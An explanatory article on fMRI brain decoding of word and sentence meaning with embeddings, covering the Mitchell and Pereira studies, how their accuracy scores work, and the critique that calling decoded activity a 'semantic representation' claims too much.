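# What counts as a "semantic representation" in brain decoding studies, and why the label is given too freely

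## How brain decoding studies of meaning work

Brain decoding is the attempt to work out, from a recording of someone's brain activity, what that person was looking at, hearing, reading or thinking about. Early studies mostly used pictures and film clips, and decoded activity from the visual areas of the brain. Later studies used words, and then whole sentences, and tried to recover their meaning. Researchers who succeed often conclude that the activity they recorded is a "semantic representation", a state of the brain that stands for what the words mean. Critics say this label is applied too freely. Much of the dispute is about what these studies measure and how they score their results.

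### Brain images and word vectors

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, not the firing of nerve cells itself. The scanner takes a separate reading for each of many thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (Pereira, Lou and colleagues, 2018) used voxels two millimetres on a side and kept only those in grey matter, about 50,000 per person.

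The blood response that fMRI measures is slow. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, a survey of more than thirty studies, put the time resolution of fMRI at three to six seconds, in which a person can read a dozen words or more. Experimenters who want a clean image of the response to one word therefore show it alone or in a short context and leave a gap before the next. Because the signal is also noisy, they repeat the whole set several times and combine the repetitions. For the word "apartment", for example, the result is a list of 50,000 numbers.

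Nothing in that list identifies the meaning of "apartment", so researchers need a second list of numbers that represents it, usually a word embedding. A program computes a word's embedding from the contexts in which the word occurs in a very large body of text. This relies on the old idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Clarinet" and "accordion" both often occur near "play", "music" and "instrument", while "butterfly" mostly does not, so the first two should get similar lists.

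There are several ways to build these lists of numbers. GloVe, which Pereira and colleagues used, starts from a table of how often each word occurs near each other word and compresses it. Word2vec adjusts the lists until the average of the neighbouring words' lists is good at predicting the word in the middle. Both typically give each word 300 numbers, and both learn from tens of billions of words of text. Treating the 300 numbers as coordinates makes each word a point, or vector, in a 300-dimensional space. The usual measure of closeness is the correlation between two vectors, or the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Pereira and colleagues call the vectors "semantic" because earlier studies found that this closeness tracks people's judgments of how similar two words are, although a word's contexts also reflect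 other things, such as its grammar.

### Decoding and encoding

Given a brain image and a vector of features for each word, a researcher can build an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the features, or a decoding model, which predicts the features from brain activity. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes a chain of three spaces: the stimuli, the features, and the activity of the voxels. The step from stimuli to features can be arbitrarily complicated, and for GloVe it is very complicated. The step between features and voxel activity is a weighted sum, and only its direction differs between the two kinds of model.

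In the lecture *Encoding and Decoding Models*, Pereira (2018) explained that researchers use an encoding model to ask "does my representation predict activation?" and a decoding model to ask whether they can infer the representation, and with it the stimulus, from the activation. "Representation" here means the list of features the researcher supplied, although the same word is also used for whatever is in the brain.

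The weighted sum comes from regression, and nearly always from a variety called ridge regression. Take the decoding case. Let $X$ be a table with one row per word and one column per voxel, and let $z$ be the values of a single embedding dimension for those same words. The task is to find a weight for every voxel, collected in $b$, and a constant $b_0$, that make the following as small as possible:

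$$\lVert Xb + b_0 - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the problem would have no sensible answer, because with 5,000 voxels and 180 words, countless sets of weights reproduce the 180 known values exactly, most of them by fitting noise. An embedding with 300 dimensions requires 300 such regressions, each with its own $\lambda$, and their outputs together form the decoded vector for a brain image.

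A model that has fitted noise will still perform well on the data used to fit it, so it has to be tested on new data. How new the data must be depends on what one wants to conclude. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, gave the example of a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would succeed on new recordings of the same two photographs even if the recordings came from the retina, because any two photographs differ in many ways. Only success with other cats and dogs would suggest that the activity distinguishes the categories. For the same reason, studies of word meaning test the model on words whose brain images were not used to fit it.

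This method is still standard, and its logic has hardly changed since 2008, although the features have improved a great deal. Studies of people listening to or reading continuous text add a step to account for the slow blood response. As Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* describes, they copy every feature at several time delays and use regression to fit a weight for each copy. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) takes its vectors from large language models, uses delays of two to eight seconds and a ridge penalty, and tests the result on a stretch of scanning left out of the fit. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also uses ridge regression and held-out runs.

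### Sixty nouns and twenty-five verbs

*Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008), an encoding study, set the pattern for later studies of language. The researchers scanned nine people while they looked at 60 concrete nouns, each shown with a picture of the thing it names. The nouns came from twelve categories, such as animals, tools, vegetables and vehicles, with five nouns in each, and every item appeared six times.

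Their features were much simpler than GloVe's and easy for a person to interpret. The team picked 25 verbs for basic sensations and actions, including "see", "taste", "eat", "push", "run" and "fear". They based this choice on a conjecture that the brain's knowledge of objects rests largely on how people perceive and handle them. They counted how often each noun occurred near each verb in a trillion-word collection of text, then scaled each noun's 25 counts to a vector of length one. "Celery" gets 0.84 for "eat", and "airplane", in the version Pereira showed in his lecture, gets 0.87 for "ride".

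The model then says that the activity $y_v$ of voxel $v$ for a word $w$ is

$$y_v = \sum_{i=1}^{25} c_{vi}\, f_i(w)$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the word's value on verb $i$, and $c_{vi}$ is a weight for how strongly that verb drives that voxel. Each verb in effect gets a brain image of its own, and the prediction for "celery" is a blend of the 25 images in which the one for "eat" dominates. With so few features per voxel the authors could use ordinary multiple regression.

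To test the model, they left out two nouns, fitted it to the other 58, and predicted images for the missing pair. They then matched the two predictions to the two real images in whichever way fit better, comparing only the 500 voxels that had responded most consistently in training. Guessing would produce the correct match half the time. Over all 1,770 possible pairs, accuracy for the nine participants' models ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.77. Head motion seems to explain much of the variation between participants, since accuracy was lower for those who moved more.

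In follow-up tests, Mitchell and colleagues also removed from training every noun in the same categories as the two test words. The model for "celery" and "airplane", for example, had seen no vegetables or vehicles. Mean accuracy dropped only to 0.70. It dropped to 0.62 when both test words came from one category, such as "celery" and "corn". They also tried 115 other feature sets, each built from 25 words chosen at random from a list of frequent words. These averaged 0.60, and the best reached 0.68. So almost any set of co-occurrence counts predicts the brain images to some extent, and the sensorimotor verbs predict them noticeably better.

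The learned images also partly matched what was known about the functions of different brain regions. The image for "eat" showed strong activity in a region that other researchers had linked to taste, the image for "push" in one associated with planning movements, and the image for "run" in one associated with seeing bodies move.

### A decoder for any topic

Sixty concrete nouns are a small part of the language. Pereira and colleagues wanted a decoder that would work for any topic, including abstract ones, but nobody can lie in a scanner long enough to see 30,000 words several times each. So they chose the training words so that a few would cover the whole embedding space.

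They took GloVe vectors for about 30,000 common words and used a clustering algorithm to sort the words into 200 related groups. Most groups were easy to interpret, such as dwellings, body parts, virtues and manners of speaking. They dropped 20 that were not and picked one representative word by hand from each of the remaining 180. The chosen words were 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 23 adjectives, 6 adverbs and one function word, ranging from "bird" and "apartment" to "pleasure" and "deceive".

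Most words are ambiguous, so the sixteen participants saw each target word in a sentence, with a picture, or in a "cloud" of five words from the same cluster, and were told to think about its meaning in that context. Each format took a two-hour session, with four to six repetitions of every word. The main analysis used a single brain image per concept, averaged across the three formats.

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each person, using 5,000 of the 50,000 voxels. To choose them, they tested how well each voxel, together with its 26 immediate neighbours, predicted the embedding dimensions within the training set, and kept the voxels that did best on any one dimension. They then used ridge regression to decode the embedding vectors from those voxels. They trained on 170 concepts, decoded vectors for the other 10, and repeated this with a different 10 each time until every concept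 had been held out.

Mean pairwise accuracy for the concepts was 0.77, the same as in the 2008 study, though this study used a far more varied set of words and predicted in the opposite direction. Accuracy was above chance for each of the sixteen participants. When each format was used alone, mean accuracy was lower, at 0.73 for pictures, 0.69 for sentences and 0.64 for word clouds. Only seven participants passed the significance test with word clouds.

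The team then applied decoders trained only on those 180 concepts to brain images of people reading sentences. Eight of the original participants read 384 sentences from short encyclopedia-style passages on 24 topics. Six participants read 243 sentences on 24 other topics, some of them from first- or third-person stories. The funding agency developed this second set, and the scanning took place after the team had handed over its decoder, so the team could not have tuned the decoder to that test. The target vector for each sentence was the average of the GloVe vectors of its content words.

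Each cell in the table gives two mean scores, the first for the 384 sentences and the second for the 243. The last two columns are for a decoder that used only voxels in the brain's language network or only voxels in its visual network.

| Test | Whole brain | Language network | Visual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, sentences on different topics | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.69 |
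| Pairwise, same topic, different passages | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Pairwise, same passage | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Rank accuracy, all sentences | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.65 |

A pair on different topics might be a sentence about an accordion and one about a butterfly. A pair on the same topic might be a sentence about an accordion and one about a clarinet, and a pair from the same passage would be two sentences about the accordion. Even for pairs from the same passage, every participant's whole-brain decoder beat chance. The scores did not depend on differences in the number of content words between the two sentences, and repeating the analysis with a different kind of sentence vector gave virtually the same results.

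### What a score of 0.77 means

Both measures compare decoded vectors with vectors computed from text, and chance is 0.5 for both. Pereira and colleagues illustrate pairwise accuracy with a sentence defining an apartment and another defining arson. The decoder produces a vector from the brain image for each sentence, and one computes all four correlations between the decoded vectors and the text vectors. The pair counts as a success if the highest correlation is between a decoded vector and the text vector for the same sentence.

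Minnema and Herbelot (2019), in *From brain space to distributional space*, re-implemented the measure and wrote that rule out. With $p$ for a decoded vector, $g$ for a text vector and $r$ for correlation, a pair of words $u$ and $v$ is correct when

$$\max\big(r(p_u,g_u),\, r(p_v,g_v)\big) > \max\big(r(p_u,g_v),\, r(p_v,g_u)\big)$$

They noticed that one good decoded vector is enough for the pair to be scored as correct, even if the other is far off.

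Rank accuracy is a little stricter. One takes a decoded vector, sorts all the candidates by how well they correlate with it, and looks up the position of the right one. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so that always coming first gives 1 and always coming last gives 0.

Turned back into counts, the numbers look more modest than they do as decimals. There are 16,110 pairs among 180 concepts, and a decoder at 0.77 gets roughly 3,700 of them wrong. The rank accuracy for the concepts was 0.74, which puts the right word, on average, around 48th out of 180. For the sentences, 0.76 corresponds to about 93rd place out of 384, and 0.79 to about 52nd out of 243. (Some of the sentences ranked above the right one will be close relatives from the same passage, and Pereira and colleagues like the measure partly because it gives credit for that.)

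A decoder may not need much information to score 0.77. Karamolegkou and colleagues work through a case in which brain activity reflects only a single two-way distinction that splits the words into equal halves. About half of all pairs contain one word from each half, and the decoder gets all of these right. It performs at chance on the remaining pairs, which brings its total score to 0.75.

Minnema and Herbelot also measured how close the decoded vectors come to their targets. Their re-run gave much the same headline figures for the average participant, 0.76 for pairwise accuracy and 0.73 for rank. But the mean cosine between a decoded vector and its target was only 0.09, and $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always guesses the average, was −0.46. The decoded vectors were therefore far from their targets, though they tended to be slightly nearer to the right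 target than to the wrong ones. Averaging the predictions for all the participants raised pairwise accuracy to 0.93 and the cosine to 0.22.

Naming the exact word is harder still. In *Brain2Word* (2020), Pereira's decoder picked the right word out of 180 in 0.94% of cases, compared with 0.6% by guessing. This test was harder than the original because the decoder had not been trained on scans from the people being tested. In *Improving Brain Decoding Methods and Evaluation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues reached 2.6% without training on the test person's scans, and 4.2% after fine-tuning on them.

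The 0.77 result is still reliable, though coarse. The original study used a deliberately conservative statistical test, and the result held for every participant.

### What the authors concluded

Mitchell and colleagues concluded that they had established "a direct, predictive relationship" between word co-occurrence in text and the brain activity that goes with thinking about word meanings. They took the success of the 25 verbs as support for the view that the brain represents concrete nouns partly through sensory and motor features. They added that these features were only part of the basis, since the learned images also included frontal regions with no direct sensorimotor role. They described their model as a restricted kind of predictive theory, still far from a causal account of how the brain builds these representations.

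Pereira and colleagues reasoned that if a mapping between embedding dimensions and brain activity makes good predictions for new stimuli, this suggests that the embedding has captured "some aspects of our representation of meaning". Their mapping, trained on single concepts, generalised to sentences on topics absent from its training data, and they concluded that it can "robustly decode meanings of sentences".

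They also argued that the decoded information was not primarily visual, neither the look of the text nor the imagery it calls up, and that it "instead encodes semantic features", because most of the useful voxels lay outside the visual areas. Of the 5,000 voxels selected in each person, on average 21% were in the language network, 23% in a network that becomes active during demanding tasks, 15% in the default mode network (which earlier work had tied to semantic processing), 19% in the visual network, and the rest elsewhere. They concluded that semantic information is spread across several high-level networks, contrary to the view that it is held in a single region.

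They acknowledged that the field still lacked clearly stated, testable hypotheses about how the brain represents and combines concepts, and they offered the decoder as a tool for developing some. They summarized the decoder as able to extract "a representation of mental content from linguistic materials".

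## The argument that the label overgenerates

Pereira and colleagues inferred from their decoder's success that brain activity encodes semantic features, and researchers still make this inference. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) presents a decoder that recovers content from brain activity in Chinese, English and French, and its title calls what the languages share "cortical semantic geometry". *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) calls the features from which its decoder recovers text and images "semantic representations".

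Three months after Pereira's study appeared, Jon Gauthier and Anna Ivanova objected to this step in *Does the brain represent words?* (2018). Their quarrel is with the conclusion that researchers draw when a decoder succeeds. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. A decoder can predict the features of new words or sentences from brain activity.
2. So the activity represents those features.
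3. The features reflect meaning.
4. So the activity is a semantic representation.

Step 1 is the experimental result. Step 3 rests on the finding that distances between word vectors track people's judgments of similarity. Gauthier and Ivanova argue that the label in step 4 overgenerates. The term comes from linguistics, where a grammar overgenerates if it also produces strings that are not sentences of the language. Likewise, a criterion or definition overgenerates when it applies to cases it should exclude.

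### Where the argument lets in too much

One weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2. In a blog post, *word representations*, Gauthier discussed a well-known study from Jack Gallant's laboratory, which mapped where in the cortex different kinds of words in podcasts drew a response. He questioned the step from accurately predicting a region's activity to claiming that the region represents the word. The experiment itself establishes a regular relation between the sound at a person's ears and the activity in their brain, but many physical events are regularly related without one representing the other. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), by Kriegeskorte and Douglas, makes the same distinction. Decoding shows that information is present in a region, while calling it a representation adds the claim that the information's function is to inform the regions that receive the signal.

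Even if we grant step 2, the move from step 3 to step 4 fails because "reflect" is a loose word. Word vectors reflect meaning, but they also reflect other properties, and Gauthier and Ivanova name word frequency, syntax and hypernymy (the relation of a general term such as "bird" to a more specific one such as "robin"). If step 3 were "the features reflect grammatical category", which is also true of word vectors, the same experiment with the same score would yield a syntactic representation. If it were "the features reflect word frequency", the result would be a representation of frequency. The argument supports all of these conclusions equally well, so it gives no special support to the semantic one.

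The trouble is that the scores apply to a vector as a whole, so a decoder can do well by recovering any part of it. The single two-way distinction that was enough for a score of 0.75 in Karamolegkou and colleagues' example could be a purely grammatical one. Imagine a decoder that recovers without error whether each of Pereira's concepts is a noun, and otherwise guesses. With 128 nouns and 52 other words, 128 × 52 = 6,656 of the 16,110 pairs consist of a noun and a word of some other class. The decoder gets all of these right, and half of the remaining 9,454:

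$$\frac{6656 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9454}{16110} \approx 0.71$$

The real decoder scored 0.77. Nothing suggests that it relied on grammatical class alone, and it is hard to see how grammatical class could separate a sentence about an accordion from one about a butterfly as often as Pereira's decoder did. But the score for the concepts would look respectable even if the decoder had recovered no meaning, so showing that it did recover meaning requires evidence other than the score.

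*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) provides a real example of the mixture. The researchers trained a decoder to predict word embeddings, then examined its errors. Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right word, but the errors also carried information about syntax and some perceptual features. Where the experimenters had given the same sentences to readers and listeners, decoding from reading seemed to rely more on visual features, which makes sense if the decoder was partly picking up responses to how the words looked on the screen. Because the target was always a word embedding, someone following the four steps would have called all of this "semantic".

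Hypernymy is an odd item on Gauthier and Ivanova's list, because the relation between "bird" and "robin" is itself a matter of meaning. If a decoder recovered only how general a word is, "semantic representation" would be true of the activity but much too vague, since it would suggest far more than the decoder had found. Frequency is different, because a brain response to how common a word is could arise without any grasp of what the word means, in which case the label would be false.

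### What the evidence leaves open

Gauthier and Ivanova also question what the evidence shows. In their view, decoding studies tacitly assume that the brain turns linguistic information into a shared semantic space, then uses the result for many tasks, both linguistic and non-linguistic. They argue that the studies "vastly underdetermine" the content of these representations, the task for which the brain computes them, and the mechanisms that produce and use them. Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it also fits other, incompatible hypotheses.

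The uncertainty about content is easiest to see in Pereira's design, where the target for each sentence was an average of word vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so decoding these targets successfully can't show that brain activity distinguishes the two sentences. The decoder should work whether the activity carries who did what to whom or only that the sentence had to do with dogs, men and biting.

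A hypothesis about the task concerns what the representation is for. A reader might be building a state useful for guessing the next word, picturing a scene, or checking whether one statement follows from another. Each purpose would favour keeping some information and discarding the rest, but much of the information kept would be the same for all three, so a decoder that recovers this shared information will succeed whichever hypothesis is correct.

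Mechanisms are even harder to infer from decoding. A sentence vector can be computed by averaging word vectors, or by reading the words in order and updating a running state after each. A decoder takes the resulting vector as its target, and no part of it corresponds to either procedure. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* makes the same point about decoders in general, saying that they reveal aspects of "the product, but not the process" of the brain's computation. A decoder's success also does not show whether any later process in the brain uses the same information, because the decoder is a regression run on the experimenter's computer.

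### Seven targets for the same brain images

To show that these were more than abstract possibilities, Gauthier and Ivanova reused Pereira's brain images for 384 sentences with new decoding targets. They took seven models that turn a sentence into a vector and, for each model, trained decoders to predict its vectors from the images. Engineers had built the models for very different purposes, including translating, judging whether one sentence entails another, matching sentences with images, and classifying text as positive or negative.

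They scored the decoders by average rank, the quantity behind Pereira's rank accuracy. With 384 candidates, guessing gives an average of about 192.

Six of the seven models beat chance. The best reached an average rank of about 100, and the top four did not differ significantly. On the scale Pereira used, a rank of 100 is an accuracy of about 0.74, close to the 0.76 Pereira reported for these sentences with GloVe. If decoding a model's vectors shows that the brain represents what the model represents, then these results show that the brain represents sentences the way a translation system does, and also the way several other systems with different designs and aims do.

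The exception was the sentiment model, whose failure shows that the test can rule out a model. Pereira's sentences are encyclopedic statements such as "Piranhas have very sharp teeth and are opportunistic carnivores." A model that only has to sort text into positive and negative has little need to distinguish a sentence about piranhas from one about piano keys, so its vectors may contain little information for a decoder to recover. Decoding can apparently reject a model that discards most of what a sentence is about, but choosing among models that keep this content is harder.

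The tie among the top four models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there were eight participants and the absence of a significant difference does not show that the models fit equally well. The brain images may also be too blurred to separate them. The survey *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (Abdou, 2022) cites earlier work by Bullinaria and Levy, which concluded that the main limit on this kind of study is how little the voxel patterns for different stimuli differ. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (Gauthier and Roger Levy, 2019) described the 2018 experiment as having found "substantial differences" in decoding performance between models with different objectives. That is a fair description of the whole range, from chance up to 100, and it is somewhat at odds with the conclusion that the evaluation cannot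 tell models apart.

Gauthier and Ivanova also write that they trained the decoders on the 384 sentences and scored them on all 384, without mentioning held-out data. They may have used cross-validation, in which each sentence's decoded vector comes from a fit that excluded that sentence, so that every sentence gets a fair score. Or they may have scored the decoders on their training data. The ranks suggest cross-validation, because a regression with so many voxels would have ranked the right sentence near first, not hundredth, on its training data unless the penalty on large weights was very heavy. Gauthier and Levy do describe a proper procedure for the same brain images. They divided the sentences into eight parts, tested on each part after fitting on the other seven, and chose the penalty within the training data. The code repository that the 2018 paper cites, *Neural network brain decoding*,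 now documents this later analysis, so it does not show which procedure the earlier one used.

Even with cross-validation, this test is easier than Pereira's, whose decoder had learned only from single concepts. Here a decoder tested on one sentence about the accordion could have learned from the other three in the same passage. Participants read those sentences only eight seconds apart, and brain scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the stimulus. Any model that gives similar vectors to sentences from the same passage would benefit. This may inflate the ranks, but it also gives some support to Gauthier and Ivanova's argument, since it is another way for quite different models to succeed for a reason unrelated to their differences.

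### A shared core

A defender of the label could reasonably reply that translation, entailment and image matching may all require a model to work out what a sentence means. The six successful targets would then share a core of meaning, the decoders would be recovering that core, and all six results would confirm a semantic representation.

This disagreement is already present in Pereira's own study, where replacing averaged word vectors with skip-thought vectors gave virtually the same results. Skip-thought vectors come from a model that learns to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one. They have 4,800 dimensions and, unlike an average of word vectors, can reflect word order. Pereira and colleagues suggested that the vectors' more complex structure might explain why they brought no improvement, and still expected that models with subtler distinctions of meaning could help.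 On Gauthier and Ivanova's view, the same result shows that the brain images give no reason to prefer either account of what a sentence vector should contain.

To find out how much the models overlap, Gauthier and Ivanova fitted regressions between the models themselves, with no brain data involved, and asked how well the sentence vectors of one predict those of another. The reason for doing this is a simple fact about weighted sums. Suppose a decoder recovers model A's vectors from brain activity $x$, and a regression recovers model B's vectors from model A's:

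$$\hat z_A = Wx, \qquad z_B \approx M z_A$$

Suppose $W$ decodes model A's vectors from brain activity $x$, and a regression $M$ predicts model B's vectors from A's. Then $MWx$ is a decoder for B. It needs no further information from the brain, and it works to the extent that $M$ does. Success with B is therefore weak additional evidence that the brain has anything to do with B in particular. Gauthier and Ivanova concede that the decoders may be succeeding because of "something in the intersection" of the models.

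In *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, using 100 representations of English text. These included word embeddings, the successive layers of language models and translation models, and the outputs of systems that label parts of speech or names. For each representation, they compressed the GloVe vectors of the text into the 20 numbers most useful for predicting it, then tested how well those numbers predicted each of the other representations. For each target, they ranked the sources by how often one predicted it better than another on held-out text. The resulting table shows which representations carry information about which others.

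One dimension accounted for 22% of the variance in that table and a second for another 10%, well ahead of the rest. The main dimension ran from word embeddings, through the middle layers of language models, to the embedding of the next word. Tasks that need syntax and tasks that need semantics both sat near the middle layers. So systems built for different jobs overlap in a regular way, which supports the idea of an intersection. The overlap is far from complete, since the two dimensions leave about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

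Antonello and colleagues also found that brain data can separate many of these representations when examined in more detail. They used each of the 100 to predict the activity of five people listening to stories, and mapped how well it did across the cortex. They then held out two representations and their two maps, and used the transfer table to match them up. For every representation, this worked in most participants for more than 90% of the pairings. A single score for the whole brain, like the average rank, does not show this pattern. In one of the failures, the embeddings of the current word and the next word were nearly identical as predictors, because the blood response is too slow to separate them. fMRI could therefore hardly distinguish two quite different hypotheses about what the brain is representing.

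Separate evidence points to a core that different people share. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* reports that models fitted to the brains of people hearing a story in one language could predict the activity of people hearing it in another. English, Chinese and French differ in their sounds and scripts, so those are unlikely to explain the result. This leaves far fewer explanations, but meaning is not the only one, because a translated story also keeps its order of events, its changes of topic, its moments of excitement and, roughly, how common its words are.

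Both readings of the 2018 experiment can therefore be true. The successful targets probably do have a core in common, but the experiment does not identify it. The most obvious candidate is topic, since nearly any useful model of language will give different vectors to sentences about instruments and sentences about insects. Topic is part of meaning, so a decoder that recovers it has recovered something semantic, but much less than "the meaning of the sentence". The common core could also be something else, such as how concrete or how common the words are. The defender needs further evidence that the models share meaning rather than something that usually correlates with it.

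### From a good fit to a task

Later work has mostly supported the criticism about the task. That work has often used encoding models, but the disputed inference is the same.

In *Neural Language Taskonomy*, Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022) predicted brain activity using ten versions of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned for a different task. They reasoned that if a feature predicts a region's activity well, the region probably encodes information about that feature. For people reading Pereira's sentences, the best predictors were the versions fine-tuned to find which expressions refer to the same thing, recognise names, label who does what in a sentence, and divide it into phrases. They concluded that such operations "may be engaged" when people read a sentence. For people listening to a story, the best versions were those fine-tuned to detect paraphrases, summarise, and judge whether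 one statement follows from another.

The two datasets differ in material and timescale as well as in whether people read or listened, so this doesn't necessarily mean that readers and listeners do different things with language. Pereira's participants read short encyclopedic passages, and the researchers averaged each model's output over a sentence. The listeners heard a continuous narrative, and the researchers averaged the output over the words in each 1.5-second scan. A set of features might do better on one dataset because it varies usefully over that sort of material at that timescale, even if no brain performs the task engineers tuned the model for.

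*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) clearly illustrates the problem. Other researchers had found that the better a model's features are for predicting the next word, the better they predict brain activity, and had taken this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting words. Antonello and Huth confirmed the correlation across 97 representations. They then examined how two other properties of the same representations correlated with how well they predict brain activity.

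| What the representation is good at predicting | Correlation with brain fit |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.847 |
| The other representations in general | 0.864 |
| The features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

If the correlation with next-word prediction showed that the brain predicts the next word, the correlation in the last row would show that it translates into German, yet none of the five participants spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think the three correlations probably all arise because features that carry many kinds of linguistic information are useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity. They also point out that if the brain encodes a feature, a model with that feature should fit the brain better, other things being equal, but it does not follow that the brain encodes every feature found in the better-fitting models.

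Antonello and Huth also examined the layers of one language model, GPT-2 Small, where the ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily from the first layer to the twelfth. The fit to brain data peaked before the last layer, and the twelfth layer explained no significant variance beyond what the ninth explained. That result counts against a simple version of the prediction account, though Antonello and Huth add that the brain may well predict words and that they object to this kind of evidence for it.

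A more direct line of evidence has since met a similar objection. Two research groups had found that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the person hears the word, which looks like the brain predicting it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, asked whether the regularities of language could produce this effect without any prediction. Someone who has just heard "Statue of" is likely to hear "Liberty" next, so a record of the present word already contains information about the next one. They replaced the brain recordings with systems that cannot represent future words, including a description of the sound alone, and found the same apparent signs of prediction. Antonello's commentary (2026), *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, added that the problem remains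 even after a common correction, which removes from the next word's features whatever can be predicted from earlier words. Although this dispute concerns prediction, it has the form Gauthier and Ivanova described, in which researchers infer that the brain performs a task from a correlation that would exist even if it did not.

### Three remedies

Gauthier and Ivanova recommend three changes to brain decoding rather than giving it up, and Abdou repeats them in much the same terms.

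A study that claims to have found a semantic representation should state what process in the brain is supposed to produce it, what process is supposed to use it, and for what task. The claim that the brain represents sentence meaning makes few predictions beyond the success of some decoder. A more specific claim is that a region works out who did what to whom and passes the result on to the processes that answer questions. This predicts that targets without that information will decode less well from the region, and that people will answer less well when its activity is disturbed. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) give a related reason for being specific. An ordinary decoder runs backwards, from brain activity to the stimulus that caused it. If a decoder is to model what the brain does with its own activity, it should run forwards, towards the control of movement. Few studies of word meaning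 meet that standard, and a decoder whose target is a GloVe vector cannot meet it.

They next propose dividing the features into parts that a person can interpret and testing each part separately. This directly addresses overgeneration, because it replaces one score for the whole vector with separate scores for, say, grammar, frequency and topic. As Abdou recounts, Wehbe and colleagues had already used this method in 2014. They had people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and described the text with visual, grammatical, semantic, discourse and other features to see which brain areas responded to each kind. It is hard to decide which part a feature belongs in. Oota and colleagues count recognizing names as a syntactic task, while Antonello and colleagues list it among the tasks that need semantic information. A researcher who found a region that tracks names could therefore report either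 a syntactic or a semantic representation, depending on which classification they used.

The last proposal is to measure explained variance, or how much of the brain activity a set of features accounts for. Average rank is a poor measure of this because a decoder can discount unhelpful voxels and score well with little information. Two models can have the same average rank even if one predicts much of the activity in the language areas and the other predicts very little. An encoding model gives the explained variance for each voxel, and adding or removing a set of features shows what that set contributes beyond the rest. This would help to show whether "semantic" describes most of the predictable signal or only a small part of it. It would not strengthen the inference from step 1 to step 2, because activity can vary with a feature that no other part of the brain uses.

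## What "semantic" can mean, and what word embeddings contain

Researchers have to define "semantic" before they can measure how much of a brain signal is semantic, and specialists disagree on the definition. For *What We Mean When We Say Semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), 52 researchers from psychology, linguistics, neurology and related fields wrote a glossary of 17 terms, voted on every definition and printed 15 written dissents alongside. They trace part of the confusion to 1972, when the psychologist Endel Tulving described "semantic memory", a person's store of general knowledge, as a memory system of its own. Linguists had already been using "semantics" for over a century, typically for the meaning of words, while researchers who study semantic memory typically use it for concepts.

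### Five senses of the word

The glossary defines lexical semantics, or word meaning, as the system of conventional meanings that a language attaches to its sounds, signs and written forms. These meanings include more than concepts. "Dog" and "cur" can refer to the same animal, but "cur" also expresses contempt. "Guy" and "gentleman" can refer to the same man but suit different social settings.

Conceptual knowledge of dogs is what a person knows about them, whether a word, a photograph or a bark brings it to mind. Evelina Fedorenko, who co-wrote Pereira's decoding study, uses "semantic" and "conceptual" interchangeably, and argues in one of the dissents that conceptual knowledge is separate from language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, can no longer understand a description of an event but can still judge whether the event is plausible. In semantic dementia, people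 can lose conceptual knowledge while their language abilities stay intact. If Fedorenko is right, it matters whether a decoder has found language or conceptual knowledge. Word embeddings can't be used to tell the two apart, because the way people write about dogs depends on both the conventions of their language and what they know about dogs.

A sentence also has a meaning that its individual words lack. Brouwer (2025), in *Mapping meaning in the brain's language*, describes it as a mental model of a situation, which a reader builds from the words, the way they combine, and knowledge of the world. In Brouwer's theory, retrieving a word's meaning and fitting it into this model are separate processes. The first affects electrical recordings about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, and the second after 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. Most decoding research has studied the meanings of individual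 words. Even Pereira's sentence targets were averages that ignored word order, so the successful decoding of sentences is semantic in the sense of word meaning, but only very roughly in the sense of sentence meaning.

When computer scientists call a word vector semantic, they often mean only that words with similar vectors occur in similar contexts in a collection of text. Such words usually have similar meanings, but "hot" and "cold" also occur in many of the same contexts, so they tend to get similar vectors although they are opposites.

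Many philosophers use "semantic" much more broadly. For them, a state has semantic properties if it has content, meaning that it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. A state of the visual system that represents an edge as vertical is semantic in this sense, although it has nothing to do with words or with knowledge of kinds of things. Every representation would then be semantic, and a decoding study that used the label this way would be making no special claim about language.

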